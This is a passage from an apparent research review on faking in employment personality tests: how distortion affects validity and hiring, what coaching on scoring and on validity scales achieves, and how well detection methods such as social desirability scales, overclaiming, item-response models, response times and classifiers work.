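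Among real applicants, ability is only weakly related to personality scores. For conscientiousness, the correlation in field studies was .084 after correction for measurement error, so ability accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in scores. The correlation was .079 when the researchers added seven very large samples that they had left out to keep them from swamping the others. Ability may help applicants who decide to fake, but it is a very poor guide to which applicants have inflated profiles.

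### Whether distorted scores still predict job performance

Employers mostly care about criterion validity, here the correlation between test scores and job performance, which is low. Watrin, Weihrauch and Wilhelm (2022), in *The criterion-related validity of conscientiousness in personnel selection*, pooled 102 samples and found an average correlation of .17 between conscientiousness and supervisors' ratings of performance. Conscientiousness scores therefore account for about 3 percent of the variation in the ratings.

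In an influential 1996 paper, Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss argued that faking hardly affects the correlation between personality scores and job performance. They pooled studies that had used social desirability scales, which are meant to detect people who describe themselves in implausibly good terms. Scores on these scales did not predict job performance, and removing their influence from the personality scores left the correlation intact. If faking had been adding a lot of noise, removing it should have improved the predictions.

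*In support of personality assessment in organizational settings* (Ones et al., 2007) defended this position again and found little evidence that applicants' distortions ruin criterion validity. Some researchers add that faking can itself be a sign of useful skills, because an applicant has to work out what an employer expects and adapt to it, as employees often must.

The 1996 argument depends on how well social desirability scales measure faking. People who are calm and conscientious can also score high on them, so statistically removing those scores may remove some of the real trait and leave much of the faking behind. In that case, unchanged validity would be weak evidence about the effect of faking.

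A more direct test compares validity when the stakes are low and when they are high. Watrin and colleagues found a validity correlation for conscientiousness of .18 among current employees and .14 among applicants. The difference was not statistically significant, but only 10 of the 102 samples consisted of applicants. Watrin and colleagues consider it an open question whether conscientiousness scores keep their validity in real selection.

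Two later meta-analyses found clearer drops in validity. *Personality test validity differs between low-stakes and high-stakes employment settings* (Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 low-stakes samples with 215 high-stakes ones, and also analyzed matched samples separately. *Evaluating the impact of faking on the criterion-related validity of personality assessments* (Speer, Delacruz and colleagues, 2025) used 80 pairs of honest and motivated samples. The motivated people were real applicants in 25 pairs, and in the other 55 they were told to fake or to respond as if they were applying for a job.

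| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Validity, low stakes | Validity, high stakes | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watrin and colleagues | Conscientiousness, employees and applicants | .18 | .14 | 78% |
| Loy and colleagues | Unmatched samples | .17 | .13 | 76% |
| Loy and colleagues | Matched samples | .27 | .12 | 44% |
| Speer and colleagues | Paired samples, by trait | .05 to .08 higher than with high stakes | | 64–72% |

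The high-stakes correlations in the table are all between .12 and .14. The estimates differ mainly in how well the questionnaires predict performance when people have less reason to fake, and therefore in how much faking weakens that prediction.

Validity may be lower among applicants for reasons other than faking. Employers can usually measure job performance only for the people they hire. If those people all scored high on the test, their scores vary less, which makes any correlation smaller. Performance ratings for applicants also have to come later, after people have had time to change. These problems can't explain the whole pattern in Speer and colleagues' data, because validity also fell in the samples that responded to instructions, which involved no hiring. Among the real applicants, validity fell most for conscientiousness and emotional stability, the traits that applicants inflate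 most in Birkeland and colleagues' comparison.

The correlations give an estimate of the practical loss to an employer. If scores are normally distributed and an employer hires the top fifth of applicants, the people hired will average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean on the test. Multiplying that figure by the test's validity gives their expected advantage in job performance over the average applicant. The advantage is 0.17 × 1.40 = 0.24 standard deviations with a validity of .17, and falls to 0.18 with a validity of .13.

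The test is therefore less useful but still better than nothing. Dunlop, Xia and Anglim (2025) similarly conclude in *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings* that validity declines but useful prediction remains. Loy and colleagues are more cautious, recommending that employers treat evidence from low-stakes samples as provisional until they have results from real applicants.

### Who rises to the top of the ranking

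Faking can greatly change who gets hired even when it lowers validity only slightly. Watrin and colleagues give an extreme case in which three of 100 applicants fake and get the only three jobs. Everyone hired has an invalid score, although 97 percent of the applicants were honest.

For a less extreme example, suppose that 300 of 1,000 applicants fake, about the rate in the surveys. They each raise their scores by 1.5 standard deviations, and the other 700 answer honestly. The average rise across all 1,000 is 0.45 standard deviations, as in Birkeland and colleagues' meta-analysis. Suppose also that honest scores are normally distributed and that the fakers are no more or less conscientious than the others.

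An applicant would need to score about 1.49 standard deviations above the honest mean to be in the top fifth. About 7 percent of the honest applicants (48 people) and just over half of the fakers (152 people) would reach that score. Fakers would therefore take 76 percent of the 200 places, compared with about 30 percent if everyone had answered honestly.

Faking has a much smaller effect on validity. It adds 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.5² = 0.47 to a variance of 1, and this extra variance is unrelated to job performance. It therefore multiplies the correlation by 1 / √1.47 = 0.82, so a validity of .17 would become .14. This drop is about the same size as the difference between employees and applicants in Watrin and colleagues' data.

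The example would increase the standard deviation of the scores by 21 percent, whereas Hu and Connelly found that real applicants' scores were slightly less spread out, probably because inflated scores pile up at the top of the scale. Changes in rank order also seem to be smaller among real applicants than in the experiments, where the correlation between honest and faked scores has sometimes been below .50. Still, Griffith and colleagues found that these changes were large enough to affect hiring decisions.

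Griffith and colleagues had no measure of job performance, so they couldn't tell whether the people who moved up were worse at the job. Donovan and colleagues had training results and sales figures for their 162 pharmaceutical salespeople, and those who had faked performed worse than those who hadn't. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that faking reflects skills useful at work, especially in sales.

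If the employer used the questionnaire in hiring, some fakers got the job only because they had inflated their scores. They would tend to have less of the relevant traits than honest colleagues with the same scores, and that alone could make them perform worse, even if dishonesty itself had no effect.

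## Studies of coached test takers

Coaches' advice about how a questionnaire is scored should raise people's trait scores. Advice about how faking is detected may not raise them, but it can help inflated answers pass as honest ones.

Coaches often give both kinds at once, and so do many researchers who study coaching. Experiments that gave people only one kind, or compared the two, are the most useful for working out what each contributes.

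### Explaining how the test is scored

König and Jansen (2017), in *What if applicants knew how personality tests are scored?*, gave people very little advice. They asked 187 Swiss management assistants to imagine applying for a job whose advertisement mentioned all the Big Five traits, and offered 50 Swiss francs to the best 5 percent. Everyone learned that "strongly agree" is the best answer to a statement describing a desirable trait. A randomly chosen half also learned that the scorer averages the answers for each trait, after reversing some of them. The other half read about unrelated tests.

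When answering as applicants, the informed group averaged 4.53 out of 5 for conscientiousness and the others averaged 4.33. That difference equals moving two or three of the 12 answers by one step. Everyone also answered honestly half an hour later, and the researchers used those answers to adjust for differences in honest scores. After this adjustment, the effect on conscientiousness was d = 0.48. It was about 0.3 for extraversion and agreeableness, and 0.15 for emotional stability and openness, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

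Even such an obvious fact can help, because applicants in earlier interviews had often misunderstood personality tests. Some thought an employer might prefer middle answers because extreme ones could look obstinate. Others thought the test checked for consistency, so someone who had answered one statement honestly might hesitate to exaggerate their answer to a similar one. People who think this way fake less than they could, and two paragraphs of explanation can correct their beliefs.

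Even so, only 13 percent of the informed group reached the maximum for conscientiousness, compared with 2 percent of the others. Some of the informed group may have thought faking was wrong, and the surveys of applicants had found relatively little faking in Switzerland. The experiment can't measure the full benefit of knowing the scoring, because both groups knew which end of the scale was best.

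Longer coaching does not seem to have helped much more with conscientiousness. Miller and Barrett (2008) used a standard training in how to fake in *The Coachability and Fakability of Personality-Based Selection Tests Used for Police Selection*, and König and Jansen describe its effect as similar to the one they found. In another experiment, 192 people faked a Big Five questionnaire, some after video coaching. The coaching raised conscientiousness by the same d = 0.48, but raised extraversion by 0.97 and the five traits by 0.76 on average. People may need less help to guess that employers want conscientiousness.

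### Why coaching helps on some integrity tests

Employers use integrity tests to predict theft and other misconduct. Overt integrity tests include direct questions about honesty, such as what people think of theft and whether they have ever stolen from an employer. Personality-based tests, also called covert tests, measure integrity indirectly, through responses to statements about broader traits.

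*The Susceptibility of Overt and Covert Integrity Tests to Coaching and Faking* (Alliger, Lilienfeld and Mitchell, 1996) reports an experiment in which five groups took both an overt and a covert integrity test. One group simply took the tests, one faked without coaching, and the other three were coached for the overt test, the covert test or both. Coaching raised scores on the overt test far more than uncoached faking did, but neither appeared to work on the covert test.

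The likely reason is that one simple rule covers most of an overt test. People can see that the employer wants an honest employee, but they may not know how strict an answer to give. Someone might admit to a small temptation because denying it would look implausible, and lose points for it. A coach can tell them that strict answers score higher. On a personality-based test, the statements are more varied and less obviously connected with misconduct, so a simple rule is less useful.

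The coaching in the experiment also included advice on avoiding suspicion. That advice may make people fake more boldly, so the effect of the coaching may not come entirely from knowledge of the scoring. In a later experiment that extended this work, coached people had no real advantage in integrity scores over people told to fake without help, so the benefit of coaching on overt tests is less certain than the first experiment suggests.

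Coaching experiments with Big Five questionnaires found clear effects, so the results for personality-based integrity tests don't show that coaching is useless on ordinary personality questionnaires. A questionnaire like the BFI-2 is closer to an overt integrity test in that it is fairly clear which trait a statement measures and which end of that trait sounds better.

### A rumour among managers

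Outside the laboratory, people can get advice from colleagues. Landers, Sackett and Tuzinski (2011), in *Retesting After Initial Failure, Coaching Rumors, and Warnings Against Faking*, analysed the answers of 32,311 people who applied for management jobs at a nationwide retailer. Some applicants answered every statement with a 1 or a 5, the most extreme options. This became more common over time among applicants who already worked for the company, but not among external applicants.

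The researchers concluded that a rumour about how to pass was probably spreading inside the company. They inferred this from the answers, but the comparison with outside applicants makes it plausible, since employees can swap advice much more easily than applicants who don't know one another.

NeoAcademic's *Combatting Lying on Personality Tests with Interactive Warnings* (2012) reports that up to 6 percent of the applicants, nearly 2,000 people, answered this way. That figure probably misses some people who acted on the rumour. Many students in the faking experiments mixed in moderate answers to avoid suspicion, and applicants who did the same would not have been counted.

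Some internal applicants failed the test and chose to retake it. Their scores rose substantially, and they were more likely than the main sample to give only extreme answers. In Hogan and colleagues' study, by contrast, rejected applicants' scores hardly changed. The retailer's applicants may have known that the test had held them back, and the rumour gave them something new to try.

*Candidate Persistence and Personality Test Practice Effects* describes a similar pattern. Candidates who had failed changed how they answered and improved their trait scores by as much as 0.40 to 0.60 standard deviations, while those who had passed mostly repeated their first profile. Regression to the mean explains part of such a rise, but not why the retailer's repeat applicants were more likely than other applicants to give only extreme answers.

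A year after introducing the test, the retailer added a warning that appeared if someone gave only extreme answers on the first page. According to NeoAcademic, the warning reduced this behaviour by about 2 percent, presumably meaning percentage points. NeoAcademic also notes that the same strategy would earn a very low score on some other tests. Following a rumour about one test can therefore hurt people on a test that is scored differently.

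### Explaining how distortion is detected

Most research on advice about detection concerns the MMPI-2, a long questionnaire that clinicians use to assess mental disorders. Its validity scales are sets of items meant to detect exaggerated or hidden symptoms. Some people get advice about such scales before real assessments. *The Effects of Coaching on the Sensitivity and Specificity of Malingering Measures* cites a 1995 survey in which 47 to 48 percent of lawyers thought they should give clients specific information about psychological tests, including the tests' validity measures.

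Aparcero, Picard and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Coaching on Feigned Psychiatric and Medical Symptoms*, pooled 99 studies of the MMPI-2 with 19,536 participants. The studies compared people who answered genuinely, including real patients, with people who feigned or exaggerated symptoms. Some of those feigning had no coaching, while others learned about the disorder they were supposed to have, or about the validity scales and how to avoid detection.

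Information about the disorder did not change how well the scales detected feigning, but information about the scales helped people evade them. *The Impact of Different Forms of Coaching on the Structured Inventory* reports that coaching about symptoms also had little effect on the accuracy of the SIMS, another test of feigned symptoms, while coaching about the test itself reduced its accuracy.

Aparcero and colleagues found their results reassuring because the scales still separated coached feigners from genuine test takers, but the effect sizes support a more cautious conclusion. *You Can’t Pull a Fast One on the MMPI-2*, Palo Alto University's summary of the work for clinicians, presents this separation as the main lesson.

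The researchers measured the separation with g, which is d with a small correction for sample size. The F scale counts symptoms that are rare in the general population. With coaching about detection, its effect fell by 40 percent to 1.19, which implies about 1.98 without coaching. The Fp scale counts symptoms that are rare even among psychiatric patients, and its effect fell by only about 10 percent, from roughly 1.43 to 1.29.

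To see what these figures mean for individuals, suppose that scores are normally distributed and equally spread in both groups. Suppose also that a clinician sets the cutoff so that it wrongly flags 10 percent of genuine test takers. That cutoff lies 1.28 standard deviations above the genuine group's mean, so

share of feigners caught = Φ(g − 1.28)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations from the mean.

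| Scale | g, no coaching | g, coached about detection | Caught, no coaching | Caught, coached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1.98 | 1.19 | 76% | 46% |
| Fp | 1.43 | 1.29 | 56% | 50% |

At this cutoff, the scales would still flag coached feigners about five times as often as genuine test takers, so they remain useful, but they would miss about half of the coached feigners. Across all the scales, the effects with coaching ranged from 0.89 to 1.95, which would mean detecting between 35 and 75 percent of coached feigners. Aparcero and colleagues advise clinicians to weigh the scales together with interviews and information from other people, which makes more sense than relying on a single cutoff.

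The coached participants seem to have avoided detection partly by exaggerating less. Most feigners scored around 100 on the validity scales, where the norm is 50 and the standard deviation is 10, but those who knew about the scales tended to score lower.

### People who hide problems

The participants in that meta-analysis were trying to look ill, whereas job applicants usually want to look better than they are. Tests use different scales to detect this, such as ones that pick up claims of unlikely virtue, so the results may not apply to applicants. Less research also exists on this kind of faking. *Identifying positive impression management using the MMPI-2 and the MMPI-2-RF* (Picard, Aparcero and colleagues, 2023) pooled 27 studies in which people taking the MMPI-2 or a restructured version of it made themselves look healthier than they were.

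Berry, Baer and Wetter (1995), in *Effects of Information About Validity Scales on Underreporting of Symptoms*, tested coaching of this kind. They offered students incentives to hide symptoms on the MMPI-2 and gave them either no information, general information or detailed information about the validity scales. The scales distinguished uncoached students from a group taking the test normally, but were much worse at distinguishing either informed group. One scale, Wsd, remained more effective than the others.

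In a later experiment with psychotherapy outpatients, even brief information about the scales made the scales somewhat less accurate. The outpatients had real symptoms to hide, which makes them more like people with a reason to hide symptoms outside an experiment. Fairly general information helped participants in both experiments, so people may not need to know which items belong to which scale.

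In *Detecting Coached Underreporting on the MMPI-2 and MMPI-2-RF* (Bolinger, 2009), students took the MMPI-2 normally, then took it again a week later, this time hiding symptoms after coaching. The L and K scales, which measure claims of unlikely virtue and good adjustment, still distinguished the two sets of answers.

This result is consistent with the others. All of Bolinger's participants had coaching when they hid symptoms, so the comparison can't show how much better the scales would have worked without coaching. A scale can also distinguish two groups on average and still miss many individuals, as the figures for feigned illness show.

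### What each kind of knowledge adds

In one experiment, 207 people answered a personality test honestly, then faked it after reading nothing, chapters from a commercial book on faking such tests, or those chapters plus another on avoiding lie-detection scales. Readers of the book raised their scores more than the others, mainly on the traits the chapters covered. Those who read the extra chapter also scored lower on an impression management scale while raising their trait scores.

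Other experiments that combined the two kinds of advice had similar results. The video coaching that raised Big Five scores by 0.76 on average raised scores on an impression management scale by only 0.06. In the later integrity-test experiment, coached people scored no higher than uncoached fakers, but they largely avoided claiming the unlikely virtues that can expose faking.

Knowing how a Big Five questionnaire is scored can raise fakers' conscientiousness scores by about half a standard deviation (0.48) more than faking unaided, and the gain may be larger for other traits. This would move the typical faker from about the 73rd percentile to about the 86th, though the estimate is rough because it adds effects from different experiments. Knowing the detection method mainly helps people hide the distortion.

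An old applicant profile could therefore be inflated even if its scores on the detection scales were normal, especially if the applicant had prepared for the test. Someone building an emulation would gain more from seeing the recorded answers than from either kind of coaching, because the record would also include the person's answers on any detection scales.

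## How well faking can be detected

A method for detecting faking can miss people who faked or flag people who answered honestly. The hit rate is the share of fakers it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest people it flags. Most methods produce a score, and lowering the cutoff catches more fakers but also flags more honest people. A hit rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false-positive rate at the same cutoff.

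For more than 100 years, psychologists have looked for a reliable way to detect faking. Röhner and colleagues report that no method is widely accepted and that all of them misclassify some people. A full set of answers is too much for a person to take in, and according to *Lying on the Dissection Table*, people who try to spot faking by reading the answers probably do no better than chance.

### Claims of unlikely virtue

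The most common way to detect faking is with a social desirability scale. Few people can honestly give the most flattering answers to its statements, so scorers treat a high score as a sign of faking.

*Detecting Faking on a Personality Instrument Using Appropriateness Measurement* (Zickar and Drasgow, 1996) describes how psychologists built two scales for detecting faking on the original MMPI in the 1940s. For the L scale, they wrote claims that are rarely true, such as reading every newspaper editorial every day. For the K scale, they compared psychiatric patients whose profiles looked normal with people without a disorder, and kept the statements that the two groups answered differently. Even then, Meehl and Hathaway concluded that L seldom exposes deception by people who are fairly normal and sophisticated, which describes most job applicants.

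Personality researchers more often use the Marlowe-Crowne scale, which has 33 true-or-false statements, or Paulhus's Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, which has 40 statements and separately scores impression management and self-deceptive enhancement. One of Paulhus's statements is that the respondent never gossips about other people's business.

Researchers score Paulhus's inventory either by counting only the extreme answers or by averaging all of them. Suppose two people rate ten flattering statements from 1 to 7. One gives three 7s and seven 3s, and the other gives ten 5s. Counting answers of 6 or 7 gives the first person 3 points and the second none. Averaging gives them 4.2 and 5.0, so the second person appears to be faking more.

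Zickar and Drasgow tested how well a 13-item social desirability scale detects faking, using data from a United States Army experiment with a personality inventory that included the scale. They analyzed responses from 291 people told to answer honestly, 550 told to present themselves in a good light, and 491 told the same but also coached with feedback on three practice items. At a cutoff that wrongly flagged 5 percent of the honest group, the scale caught 28 percent of the uncoached fakers and 62 percent of the coached ones. At a cutoff that wrongly flagged 0.5 percent, it caught 1 percent of the uncoached fakers and 14 percent of the coached ones.

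The coached fakers were easier to catch because they faked more. Their trait scores were about one standard deviation above those of the honest group, compared with half a standard deviation for the uncoached fakers. The feedback taught them which answers look good, not how to avoid detection. Advice on avoiding detection makes fakers harder to catch.

More recent experiments give conflicting results on how useful these scales are. Monaro, Mazza and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting faking-good response style in personality questionnaires with four choice alternatives*, had 120 young adults complete two social desirability scales twice, once honestly and once as if applying for a job they wanted. Faking raised the average score by nearly two standard deviations on each scale. Computer classifiers using the scores from a single scale correctly sorted 80 to 84 percent of the answer sets as honest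 or faked, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Mazza, Monaro and colleagues (2019), in *Introducing Machine Learning to Detect Personality Faking-Good in a Male Sample*, had much less success with the validity scales of the MMPI-2-RF, a restructured version of the MMPI-2. When people could take their time, classifiers using only those scales were right 55 to 65 percent of the time. The cutoffs in the test's manual did even worse. In the main sample, 67 of the 135 people were faking, but the cutoffs flagged only 12 people, so they caught at most 18 percent of the fakers. In a new sample of 40, half of them faking, they flagged nobody.

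### Exaggeration or real virtue

A person who never gossips and a person who lies about it give the same answer. Social desirability scales rest on the assumption that far more people who give such answers are lying than telling the truth, and a good deal of evidence now counts against it.

Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott (2021), in *Are social desirability scales desirable?*, pooled 41 samples with 8,980 participants who had completed a social desirability scale and played an economic game, such as the dictator game, in which one player receives some money and decides how much of it to give to another. The researchers reasoned that scale scores should correlate negatively with generosity if high scorers are exaggerating their virtues, and positively if they really are more virtuous.

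Across the studies that Lanz and colleagues reviewed, scores on social desirability scales correlated .04 with generosity. In studies that measured impression management and self-deceptive enhancement separately, the correlations were .07 for impression management and .03 for self-deceptive enhancement. Lanz and colleagues conclude that the scales don't clearly measure either bias or virtue, and they advise researchers and practitioners to stop using them.

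Their advice is reasonable, but a correlation near zero is harder to interpret than they suggest. Generous people can exaggerate too, so even a perfect measure of exaggeration might be unrelated to generosity. The participants were also taking part in research, and most had little reason to impress anyone, so applicants' scores might contain more deliberate faking than theirs.

Lanz and colleagues also review more direct evidence that the scales partly measure real traits. Connelly and Chang's 2016 meta-analysis compared people's self-descriptions with descriptions by people who knew them. Scores on Paulhus's inventory reflected some bias in self-description, but reflected real traits more. The friends and relatives may have been flattering too, which would make exaggeration look like a real trait. A study by Zettler and colleagues avoids this problem. It gave people a chance to cheat, and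 those with higher impression management scores cheated less.

An employer who rejects applicants for scoring high on these scales could therefore be turning away some of the more honest ones. The 1996 defence of personality tests by Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss also relied on the scales, so the same evidence weakens it.

Röhner and colleagues used machine learning to look for links between 260 people's faked answers to an extraversion questionnaire and their scores on other scales. The faked answers mostly did not reveal who had scored high on impression management. But people high in self-monitoring, the tendency to adapt one's behaviour to the situation, faked their answers to some statements differently from people low in it. A method that looks for one typical pattern of faking may therefore miss certain kinds of people.

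### Claims to recognize things that don't exist

An overclaiming questionnaire asks people which items on a list they recognize or have experience with, and some of the items are invented. Nobody can truthfully claim an invented item, so the scorer can count false claims without judging whether a person who claims to be unusually virtuous really is.

Zickar and Drasgow describe a 1984 study in which Anderson, Warner and Spector asked real applicants for various jobs which tasks they had performed before. The list included a few tasks that don't exist, such as "matrixing solvency files". Almost half of the applicants claimed experience with at least one of these, and those applicants also inflated their experience with real tasks.

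Some of the false claims were probably honest mistakes. A person might assume that an unfamiliar phrase is another company's name for something they have done. If a list contained five invented tasks and an honest applicant had a 5 percent chance of misreading each one, about 23 percent of honest applicants (1 − 0.95⁵) would claim at least one. A scorer can reduce this problem by requiring several false claims before flagging anyone, but will then miss people who exaggerated only a little.

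The method also measures exaggerated knowledge or experience, and people who fake their personality answers may not exaggerate these. An applicant might avoid claiming skills that an interviewer could ask about and still answer every statement about reliability with a 5. The 1984 study shows that many applicants make false claims, but it doesn't show how accurately those claims identify people who fake a personality questionnaire.

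### Answers that don't fit together

Some methods use only the ordinary trait statements and look for unusual patterns in the answers. In 2007, Kuncel and Borneman proposed one such method for detecting faking. The basic idea is older, since the MMPI's F scale already counted rare answers.

An unusual pattern can have many causes, and some measures of inconsistency do little to detect faking. *Careless responding detection revisited* lists 14 indices for detecting people who answer without paying attention, including the longest run of identical answers and contradictory answers to statements with similar meanings. But a careful faker may answer very consistently. In an experiment that Zickar and Drasgow describe, an MMPI scale that measures inconsistency detected people who had answered at random, but not people who had simulated a psychological disorder.

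Zickar and Drasgow's own method tests for a more specific mismatch. Some statements are easier to fake than others because the best answer is obvious. A faker should therefore look better on the easy statements than on the hard ones, whereas someone who has a lot of the trait should look good on both.

They began with item response theory, which relates a person's trait level to the probability of each answer. With two possible answers, the probability of the favourable one is

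P = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.7a(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's trait level, b is the trait level at which the two answers are equally likely, and a is how sharply the statement separates people above and below that level. The model for faking assumes that people answer the easily faked statements as if their θ were half a standard deviation higher, and the others honestly. The index compares the two models:

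likelihood ratio = probability of the answers if faking / probability of the answers if honest

Suppose the hard statements suggest someone has an average trait level, and that ten easily faked statements all have a = 1 and b at the average. An honest person would have a .50 chance of giving a favourable answer to each, and a faker would have a .70 chance. Each favourable answer multiplies the ratio by .70 / .50 = 1.4, and each unfavourable one multiplies it by .30 / .50 = 0.6. With nine favourable answers out of ten, the ratio is 1.4⁹ × 0.6, or about 12, so the answers are about 12 times as likely from a faker as from an honest person. With five out of ten, it is about 0.4, which favours honesty. In practice the person's trait level is uncertain, so the calculation has to average over the possible levels.

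Zickar and Drasgow identified the statements that were easy to fake by comparing a few coached fakers with a few honest people, and left both groups out of the main test. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, an index that combined two traits caught 53 percent of coached fakers and 26 percent of uncoached ones, slightly fewer than the social desirability scale caught. At a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent, the index was clearly better than the scale, catching 30 percent of coached fakers and 9 percent of uncoached ones. Zickar and Drasgow still judged both methods too weak for most practical uses.

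For this to work, a questionnaire also needs a balance of statements that are easy to fake and statements that are hard to fake. Fakers barely differ from honest people if only a few statements are easy to fake, and if nearly all are, few remain that can show a high scorer is really average. In the Army inventory, 15 to 62 percent of statements were easy to fake, depending on the trait.

Other methods check how well a person's answers fit a single model of honest answering, without a separate model of faking. *Using Overt and Covert Items in Self-Report Personality Tests* used two such measures, called infit and outfit. Outfit is the average of

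(answer − expected answer)² / expected variance

across all the statements. Infit is similar but gives more weight to statements that are informative about people at that trait level. Both should be close to 1 for a typical person, and a value above 2 suggests an unusual pattern.

These measures depend on most people being honest, because the model learns what is normal from the same group it is checking. The researchers therefore mixed the answers of 134 sincere people with those of only five fakers, less than 4 percent of the total, and repeated this 500 times with different fakers. If 30 percent of applicants fake, as the surveys suggest, the model would partly learn to treat faking as normal, and some honest applicants could start to look unusual.

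Comparisons between honest and faking groups can also mislead when the groups differ in other ways. In 1989, Lanning combined several scales of the California Psychological Inventory into a formula that caught 67 percent of fakers and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of honest respondents, far better than the Army results. But his fakers were all college students, while his honest group was a broad mix of people, so the formula may have partly detected who was a student, as Zickar and Drasgow point out.

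### Estimating how much each person faked

Newer statistical models try to measure faking and traits at the same time. For each statement, they use how its answers relate to the trait and how desirable each answer would look to the employer. Researchers get the desirability ratings from a separate group, who rate every possible answer from an applicant's point of view. A person whose answers follow these ratings more closely than their traits would predict gets a higher faking score.

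Telling faking apart from a high level of the trait is difficult with ordinary questionnaires, because the highest answer is usually also the most desirable one. Seitz and colleagues point out that with only one trait and perfectly matching desirability ratings, the model has no unique solution. Statements on which a moderate answer looks best help more, because people with a lot of the trait should go past that answer and fakers should stop at it. Such statements are scarce. In the bank's personality test that Seitz and colleagues analysed earlier, desirability rose with the answer on 87.5 percent of the statements.

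The faking score is also relative, so zero means that someone faked as much as the average person in the sample, not that they answered honestly. *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?* could therefore show that applicants faked more than employees, but the score can't establish that a particular applicant faked at all.

Most of these models assume that a person fakes to the same degree throughout a questionnaire. *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* (Seitz and Ulitzsch, 2026) presents a model in which people can change strategy from one statement to the next. It treats each answer as honest, edited (the person starts from an honest answer and makes it look better), or faked without regard to the truth. It estimates the probability of each strategy from the answer and the time it took.

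The invented figures below show the calculation for one very flattering answer given quickly. Each product is how common a strategy is multiplied by how likely the answer and response time are under that strategy. Dividing a product by the sum of all the products, .273, gives the probability that the respondent used that strategy.

| Strategy | Share of all answers | Chance of this answer | Relative chance of this time | Product | Probability |
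|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | .50 | .10 | 1.0 | .050 | 18% |
| Edited | .25 | .30 | 0.8 | .060 | 22% |
| Faked outright | .25 | .50 | 1.3 | .163 | 60% |

Outright faking is the best guess here, but it would be wrong 40 percent of the time.

Seitz and Ulitzsch applied the model to 1,824 applicants for police training in Germany in 2023 and 2024. The applicants rated 31 statements about emotional stability, extraversion and conscientiousness, each on its own screen so that the computer could time every answer. The model classed about 49 percent of the answers as honest, 26 percent as edited and 25 percent as faked outright. The honest share ranged from 29 to 66 percent depending on the statement.

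The model assigned 614 applicants, about a third, to the honest strategy on every statement. Only 17 appeared to fake outright on every statement. People who faked mostly switched between editing and outright faking. By this count, two thirds of the applicants faked at least one answer, while a review that Seitz and Ulitzsch cite puts the share of applicants who fake at 20 to 40 percent. The model's figure may be higher because it includes anyone with a single doctored answer, and because the model makes many mistakes about single answers.

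Seitz and Ulitzsch measured those mistakes with simulated data, since nobody knows which answers the real applicants faked. They generated answers from the model and checked how often it identified the right strategy. It was correct for 63.3 percent of answers, compared with 58.5 percent when it ignored response times. Calling every answer honest would have been right about half the time. Accuracy could be lower with real people, who don't behave exactly as the model assumes. Seitz and Ulitzsch advise caution about single answers and recommend looking for general trends in the results for a person or a statement.

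### Response times

Studies disagree on whether faking slows people down. Researchers have suspected for decades that lying takes longer, because people have to work out the truth and then replace it. A meta-analysis by Maricuţoiu and Sârbescu, which Mazza and colleagues cite, found that honest people answered faster, but only when they agreed with a statement. Some other studies have found that fakers are faster.

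Seitz and Ulitzsch's results could explain the conflict. The median time was 5.9 seconds for honest answers, 6.5 for edited ones and 4.7 for those faked outright. Editing takes longer because it adds a step, while people who fake outright can skip remembering how they really behave. The model classified the answers partly by response time, so these medians don't independently confirm the explanation.

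The groups' response times also overlap a great deal. Within each group, answers typically differed from the median by two to three seconds, more than the group medians differed from one another. A rule such as "anyone slower than six seconds is faking" would therefore flag some editors, miss most people who fake outright, and wrongly flag many honest people who read slowly.

### Classifiers trained on known fakers

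Researchers can train a machine-learning classifier to detect faking by giving it answers, scores and response times from people they know to be honest or faking. The classifier finds a rule that separates the two groups, without needing a theory of how people fake. The rule will usually work well on the people whose data it was trained on, so the important test is how well it works on other people.

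Mazza and colleagues' experiment shows how much difference this makes. In it, 175 male graduates in their twenties and early thirties answered the MMPI-2-RF either honestly or while faking good. Some could take their time, and the rest were told to answer as fast as possible. The researchers trained five kinds of classifier on 135 of the men and evaluated them with cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back a tenth of the group and tests the classifier on it. They then recruited the other 40 men, half for each timing condition, as a separate test.

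Without time pressure, the five classifiers were 97 to 100 percent accurate in cross-validation but got only 15 to 17 of the 20 new men right (75 to 85 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for 15 out of 20 is about 51 to 91 percent, so a classifier with that score might be little better than guessing. With time pressure, all five got 19 of the 20 new men right.

| Information used | New men, no time pressure | New men, time pressure |
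|---|---|---|
| Selected scores and times | 75–85% | 95% |
| Validity scale scores only | 55–65% | 90–95% |
| Times only | 70–75% | 90–95% |

Completion time alone explained much of the success without time pressure. Fakers took 11.6 minutes on average to complete the first 112 statements, and honest people took 7.5. Classifying everyone who took more than nine minutes as a faker was 96 percent accurate in cross-validation and 75 percent accurate on the new men. This rule could easily fail elsewhere, because it would flag slow readers, and in Seitz and Ulitzsch's data the most thorough kind of faking was the fastest.

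Mazza and colleagues think time pressure helps because hurried fakers can't consider whether their answers are believable. It may work less well on other questionnaires. Monaro and colleagues also put half of their participants under time pressure, and it had no significant effect on the faked scores.

Monaro and colleagues also tracked mouse movements, on the theory that a liar's hand may start toward the true answer and then turn away. Classifiers using both scales' scores and mouse speed on one of the scales reached 85 to 87 percent accuracy in cross-validation, only slightly better than the 80 to 84 percent from one scale's scores alone. The researchers had no separate group of people to test the classifiers on.

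Mouse speed and timing alone were 76 to 83 percent accurate on one scale but only 55 to 57 percent on the other. The researchers suggest that the second scale's longer and often negative statements slowed everyone down, which hid the difference between honest people and fakers. Another explanation is that the speed data partly reflected which answers people chose, because the four answer buttons stayed in fixed positions and the software recorded the direction of movement as well as the speed. On the scale where the method worked, honest people's average vertical speed was positive and fakers' was negative, as it would be if the groups were choosing different buttons. On the other scale, 8 of the 13 statements were negative, so fakers would have moved toward different buttons on different statements and the effect would have largely cancelled out. If this is right, the accuracy figures overstate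 how much evidence of lying the mouse data added.

### Why applicants are harder to catch

Most of these accuracy figures come from studies in which researchers asked people to fake. Researchers can count detection errors only if they know who faked, and nobody knows that about real applicants. The figures are probably too high for detecting faking when selecting real applicants.

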